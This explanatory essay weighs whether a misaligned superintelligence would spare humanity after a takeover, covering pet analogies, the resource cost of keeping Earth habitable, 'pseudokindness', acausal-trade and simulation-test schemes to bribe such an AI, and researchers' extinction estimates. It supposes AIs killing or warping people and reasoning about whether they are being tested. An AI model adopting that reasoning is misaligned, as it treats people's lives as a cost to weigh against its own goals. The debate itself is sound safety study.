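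He used to draw a darker conclusion from the same comparison. In Axios' *Humans must merge with machines* (2018), he said that humans pushed other primates into "a very small habitat" when they became much smarter than them. He compared even the jungles where apes still live to big cages, and called this "one possible outcome for us".

Conservation figures support Musk's earlier view. Africa may have had around a million chimpanzees in 1900, though that is little more than a guess, and it now has roughly 170,000 to 300,000. The western subspecies declined by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, when conservation was already well established and the law protected chimpanzees almost everywhere they lived. Hunting and disease killed many of them, and farms and mines took over their forests. The same decline in humans would leave 1.6 billion people. When Musk launched xAI, Dazed (2023) made a similar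 objection, that people are intensely curious about nature but have still wiped out entire species.

Mountain gorillas have done better than chimpanzees. Their numbers have grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, thanks to armed rangers, vets and money from tourists. A more powerful species can therefore rescue a weaker one if enough of its members want to. A superintelligence that wanted to protect people would be much better at it than humans are at protecting apes, because it would not have to contend with poachers or underfunded parks. The chimpanzees' decline is evidence of what happens when concern is weak and competes with other aims, but it doesn't show that an AI would care about people at all.

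Laboratory chimpanzees are a closer match for Musk's argument, because people kept them out of curiosity. Researchers wanted them because they are so similar to humans, and infected them with hepatitis and HIV. In 2011 an expert committee concluded that most such research in the United States had become unnecessary, partly because scientists had other methods. By the end of 2015 the government had stopped supporting invasive experiments on chimpanzees. Once scientific interest in them faded, the animals survived because people felt responsible for them, and many went to sanctuaries. A curious AI that felt no such responsibility would have no such reason to keep humans alive after it lost interest in studying them.

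### Pets

The idea that machines might keep people as pets is older than Musk's argument. Writers often credit it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, based on a 1970 Life magazine article by the journalist Brad Darrach. The article quotes Minsky as saying that once computers took control, people would survive at their sufferance: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky later denied making another prediction that the article attributed to him, that a machine would match an average human within three to eight years, so the wording of the pets remark may be Darrach's.

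Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, wondered in March 2015 whether people would become gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. By June he was more optimistic, telling a conference in Texas that machines would be smart enough to know that they had to preserve nature, and that humans are part of nature. He thought being a pet might be pleasant, and had started feeding his own dog fillet steak on the principle of "do unto others". However, a machine could be smart enough to preserve nature and still not want to.

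A stronger argument than Wozniak's for humans being kept as pets is that kindness to weaker creatures can arise by accident. Americans spend around $150 billion a year on their pets, and some pay for cancer treatment for elderly dogs that never worked as guard or herding dogs. Evolution did not select people for loving dogs as such. One plausible explanation is that people evolved a strong urge to look after babies, and that large eyes and helplessness trigger the same urge in other species. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect training to leave an AI with accidental preferences, and an AI that has learned from human writing might become fond of people by accident too.

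They reply that an AI that liked having pets would probably not choose humans. People choose pets that are affectionate, clean and easy to feed, rather than the animals most closely related to them or most in need of a home. A superintelligence could design its own pets from scratch to suit tastes that may be nothing like ours, and it is hard to see why the result would be human.

If the AI did start with humans, it might change them. People liked some things about wolves and changed the rest. Dogs are tamer than wolves, with smaller teeth and, in many breeds, floppy ears. Pugs struggle to breathe through their flattened faces, and vets deliver most bulldog puppies by caesarean section because their heads are so large. There are now several hundred million dogs and only about 250,000 wolves. An AI could change humans much faster by editing their genes or brains, and its pets might end up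 as different from humans as pugs are from wolves.

This reply is convincing if the AI has a general liking for pets, but weaker if it is attached to people in particular, as an owner may be to one old and smelly dog. That owner would not swap the dog for a better one or want it redesigned. Accidental preferences could take this form too, but such an attachment is more specific than a general liking for pets, and nobody has shown that training tends to produce it.

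### Would being kept be a good outcome?

Survival in captivity could be much better than extinction, but it could also be worse. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group, and another that keeps people in tanks and pokes at them. Mowshowitz doubts anyone would enjoy living in a world an AI had optimised to make people as interesting to it as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome "would likely be horrible" if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible.

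Musk says he prefers the future in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which friendly superintelligent machines look after humans and help them thrive. This is about the most attractive version of being a pet that anyone has imagined, but Mowshowitz considers it "pretty dystopian" because nearly all the humans in it lead lives that make no difference to anything and eventually choose to die.

Many people would disagree with him and happily accept a long, comfortable life in the Culture. But its machines care about what humans want, whereas an ordinary pet owner mainly wants to have a pet. Most owners are fond of their dogs, but they still decide where the dogs live, what they eat, whether they may breed and when to have them put down. If an AI kept people this way, humanity would be completely disempowered even under a kind owner, with no way to leave if the owner changed its mind.

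## Would it spare humans because it costs so little, and what odds do researchers give?

An AI might spare people even if it had no use for them and little fondness for them, as long as leaving them alone took almost none of its resources. Musk made a modest version of this argument when he remarked that killing everyone would yield only a few extra robots. In a more ambitious version, an AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap for the sunlight that reaches the planet.

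The gap would be tiny. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d (about 150 million km), sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth has a radius r of about 6,400 km, so it blocks a disc with an area of πr². The share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth is therefore

r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of a $50,000 salary is about two thousandths of a cent.

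### Is a low price a reason to pay?

Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that people don't buy things just because they are cheap. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion. Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. He will not send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. His whole fortune would buy only about two billion things at that price, and there are far more possible things than that. An AI that left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything it wanted, so it would need some reason to leave one.

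If the AI did have a reason to keep humans alive, the size of the Sun would hardly matter, because human bodies need so little power. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Some people hope that an AI would be content with a few gigawatts and never build a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky answers that a company would regard that AI as a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also find that building a tireless successor took the least effort. And an AI with a hundred different goals would keep seeking energy if more of it always helped even one of those goals a little.

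Yudkowsky is right that an AI would need a reason to spare humans, even if doing so took few resources. But a very weak reason could then be enough, so it matters a great deal how few resources it would really take and whether the AI would have any reason at all.

### Costs that the sunlight figure omits

The Sun is valuable for its mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun*, a LessWrong post, points out that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which an AI could turn into computers. If an AI wanted that mass, it could not keep Earth lit just by leaving a gap for sunlight. It would have to light Earth artificially, using the same small amount of power that Earth now gets from sunlight, or leave the whole star alone. By leaving the star alone, an AI confined to the solar system would give up a lot, but one that expected to reach billions of galaxies would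 give up very little.

For an AI with those ambitions, the main drawback of sparing humans is probably delay. The fastest way to expand might be to cover Earth with factories and let their heat boil the oceans. Keeping Earth habitable would slow the AI down, and the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies permanently out of reach during the delay. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in five billion of what is reachable. If aliens are expanding towards us and would claim the territory first, Matolcsi thinks a year's delay could lose up to one part in a hundred million.

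The delay might be much shorter than a year. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed in the comments that sparing people would slow an AI down by closer to a month. He put the total gain from killing them at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

These figures hold only if the AI would lose little by waiting. If several AIs were fighting for control, one that delayed for a few days might lose a large share of everything, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that valued resources much less if they arrived later might also refuse to wait.

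Survivors might also build a rival, which Soares thinks an AI could prevent more easily by taking people apart than by monitoring them. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is an expected loss about twice as large as that of the sunlight. But Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could guard people well enough to get the risk well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant suggested assigning several superintelligent guards to each person, which would take little energy compared with keeping the person alive.

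### Would it care a little?

Christiano's main objection to *But why would the AI kill us?* was that when keeping humans alive takes so few resources, even a tiny preference about them would decide whether the AI does so. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People would willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

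In a related exchange, Christiano argued that people probably devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures themselves want, as opposed to what people enjoy about having them around. Soares used the term "pseudokindness" for a very small preference for letting existing weaker beings get what they want. He accepted that if a trillionth of an AI's preferences were of this kind, in exactly the right form, the AI would have a decent chance of giving living people an enjoyable future.

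Christiano thinks AIs could easily have this much pseudokindness. Humans are the only intelligent species we can examine, and they have it. Evolution and training put little pressure on a preference that uses only a trillionth of an agent's resources, and if an AI has a messy collection of preferences, there are many chances for one of them to be kind. Developers also reward AIs for treating people well and train them on human writing, which Collier thinks makes their motives less alien.

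Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents that machine learning will not repeat. In Christiano's summary, these accidents were that early humans needed to trade favours, used empathy to predict each other, and couldn't track exactly who was related to them. Christiano replies that if so many separate causes made people somewhat kinder, kindness is not very hard to produce, and other minds will probably have their own causes of kindness.

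This is a good reply to anyone who puts the chance of pseudokindness near zero. But most of the causes on Yudkowsky's list come from living among creatures of similar strength, which an AI does not do during training. It might still pick up pseudokindness by imitating people, but nobody knows whether a preference learned this way would survive as the AI became a superintelligence.

Soares himself objects that an AI that cared slightly about humans might still not preserve them as they are. It might grant their wishes, including foolish ones that ruined them, or it might spend that trillionth of its resources on something close to helping humans that it liked better. He thinks that if people met a young alien species, they would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship rather than simply give them what they wanted. Similarly, people who preserved nature might rebuild it so that wild animals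 no longer suffered. If an AI improved humanity to suit its own tastes in this way, Soares would not count the result as our survival.

Christiano answered that people normally change their approach when the person they're trying to help hates the help. He said an AI doesn't need a perfect theory of human wellbeing to notice that humans don't want to die. Another participant added that an AI that was unsure how to help could leave people alone. Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would warp existing humans rather than kill them.

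If an AI has some pseudokindness, Christiano seems to have the better argument about whether people would stay alive. Soares's doubts apply mainly to whether they could live as they wished. But a tiny preference could also work against people, because an AI that would lose almost nothing by sparing them would also lose almost nothing by not doing so. Christiano himself mentions AIs that dislike humans or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

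### Could other civilisations pay for our survival?

An AI with no pseudokindness might still spare people if it expected a reward. Ordinary trade with humans is unlikely to provide one after a takeover, but someone else might. The most unusual proposal relies on acausal trade, a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. If some civilisations succeed in aligning AI and end up with vast resources, they might decide to reward AIs elsewhere that spare their makers. A misaligned AI that predicted this decision could spare humans in the hope of being rewarded.

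Simulations are one way to deliver the reward to the AI. A successful civilisation could simulate many worlds like ours, each about to build a dangerous AI. If an AI took over one of these worlds and spared its people, the civilisation would give it resources in the real world. An AI in the real world could not be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. Matolcsi traces this idea to a 2007 post by Rolf Nelson on an online message board.

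Let p be the AI's credence, or degree of belief, that it is in a test. Let R be the reward for passing, and c the cost of sparing people in the real world, both as fractions of what the AI could gain by taking everything. If failing the test earns nothing, the AI does better by sparing people when

pR > (1 − p)c

Suppose the AI thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it is in a test, and the reward for passing is one thousandth. The expected reward for sparing people is then 10⁻⁹. If the AI gives up only the sunlight, it loses about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the expected reward is about twice the loss. If sparing people instead delays the AI by a year while aliens approach, it loses one part in a hundred million. That is ten times the expected reward, so the AI does better by killing everyone.

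Matolcsi proposes a reward of ten planets for an AI that gives up one. By the same formula, the AI would need to believe that the chance it was being tested was above one in eleven. Matolcsi would run many tests to make the chance that high. To pass, an AI would have to bind itself to leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and do so before it became smart enough to find out whether its world was real. An AI that failed would usually still get a computer to run on, because Matolcsi wants to offer a reward without making a threat.

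Running more tests may help less than it seems to. Dividing both sides of the formula by 1 − p shows that the AI's choice should depend on the odds that it is in a test, multiplied by the reward. If the total reward is fixed, running ten times as many tests makes the odds ten times higher but cuts the reward for each test to a tenth, so the product stays the same. The AI's choice therefore depends on the total reward that successful civilisations would give. Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal reasoner, but thinks a high chance of being in a test might sway an AI that reasons less carefully.

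### Who would pay, and for what?

Soares had argued against such hopes before Matolcsi wrote. He said an AI that understands acausal trade would still bargain only to get more of what it wants, so it wouldn't spare humans out of generosity. A distant civilisation would have to offer it something in return, and that civilisation could trade for many other things instead. He doubted that enough such civilisations would care about humanity in particular.

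The most obvious candidates to trade with the AI for our survival are other versions of humanity. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch, so there may be branches in which people align AI and want to save those who failed. Soares replied in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that these branches might be extremely rare. If our success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, the surviving branches would have only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the weight of those that failed. Even if they traded away everything they had, they could barely get us one star.

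Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this was much too pessimistic. A few quantum events can determine which people are born, so if a single researcher can improve humanity's odds by even one in ten billion, success cannot be as rare as 75 coin flips all landing the right way. Soares agreed that changes made fifty years ago could very likely have been enough, but he expected people in such distant branches to have many other lost civilisations to rescue besides ours.

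Matolcsi wants people to commit now, while they are afraid, to paying later. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that nothing we do today can bind people who have survived and no longer have anything at stake. Other powers might also reward AIs for doing something else with Earth, and the friendly civilisations would then have to outbid them.

Soares later conceded part of the argument in a private discussion about a bet. Matolcsi convinced him that simulators could wait until a real alien species was about to launch a misaligned AI and use that as their test. Soares accepted that misaligned AIs should take such an offer if the test was convincing. But he thought the simulation would then be unnecessary, because the simulators could reveal themselves and buy the species from its AI.

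This resembles the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the most plausible way for humanity to go on living, though they don't regard it as a happy ending. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI that keeps records of the people it kills and sends probes to other stars. The probes meet aliens with a superintelligence of their own, and the aliens buy a copy of the records. The aliens might then run digital humans in an "alien zoo", for purposes we can't predict.

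The AI would only have to think that a buyer might turn up to keep such records, since storing them would take very few resources. It would not need to believe in simulations or acausal trade. But the chance of a sale gives it no reason to keep the original people alive, unless it expects buyers to offer more for people who never died. Soares expects many alien buyers to act on a whim rather than honour a bargain, which would make our future "weird rather than nice".

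### How likely is extinction after a takeover?

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives one of the most detailed estimates. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) gives a much higher one in reply. The table compares these with Christiano's guess and an earlier one by Greenblatt, both from the comments on Soares's post. All the figures assume an AI takeover has happened, so none is an estimate of how likely a takeover is.

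| Estimate, given takeover | Extinction | Deaths, including extinction | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | No separate figure | About a 50% chance that billions die | Overall judgement |
| Greenblatt's earlier comment | About 33% | 50% chance that over 99% of people die | Rough guess, which he later lowered |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average | Sum over three causes of death |
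| Levin, 2026 | About 78%, including cases with a tiny captive remnant (implied by his figures) | About 89% of people die on average | Arguments from how disasters unfold |

Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they gain it through deals with humans that they mostly keep. He defines extinction as the takeover causing every human to die within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if an AI uploads them against their will or rewires their brains until they are very different, so some of the warped futures that Soares imagines would count as fatal.

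He first considers extinction caused by industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from their own preferences or from trade with others. He allows a 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough, perhaps because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and slower expansion, he puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 15%.

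He adds 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and about 5% for killing during the takeover or to secure it afterwards, for a total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which brings expected deaths to about half of humanity. The survivors would still be disempowered.

The answer depends heavily on the 85%. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the basic argument but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even slightly: about 1% from training, 1% from trade with other branches of humanity, and most of the rest from trade with aliens. With that figure, extinction would be the likely outcome. Greenblatt himself first put the chance that more than 99% of people die at 50%, then cut it to perhaps 20%. His 2025 figure for extinction alone is slightly higher than that.

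Levin expects an AI takeover to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. He argues that people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, so the AI would have to exterminate them or lose. He also thinks hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

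People on a plane all crash together, though, whereas humanity is spread over a whole planet. A superintelligence might also disarm people before they had anything to resist. Levin's 89% matches his other figures only if every takeover kills more than 1% of people, which assumes that no takeover is nearly bloodless. He groups extinction with cases in which an AI keeps a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions, so even his estimate allows for some people surviving as pets or specimens.

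These estimates all cover weaker AIs as well as superintelligence. Greenblatt and Christiano expect weaker AIs to have more reason to kill people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to win or stay in control without doing so. An AI as powerful as the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe should have less need to kill for that reason, and people's survival would depend more on whether it cared about them at all. Soares wrote that he had not really tried to quantify his confidence that an AI's version of caring would leave people dead, and was not sure he would go above 90%.
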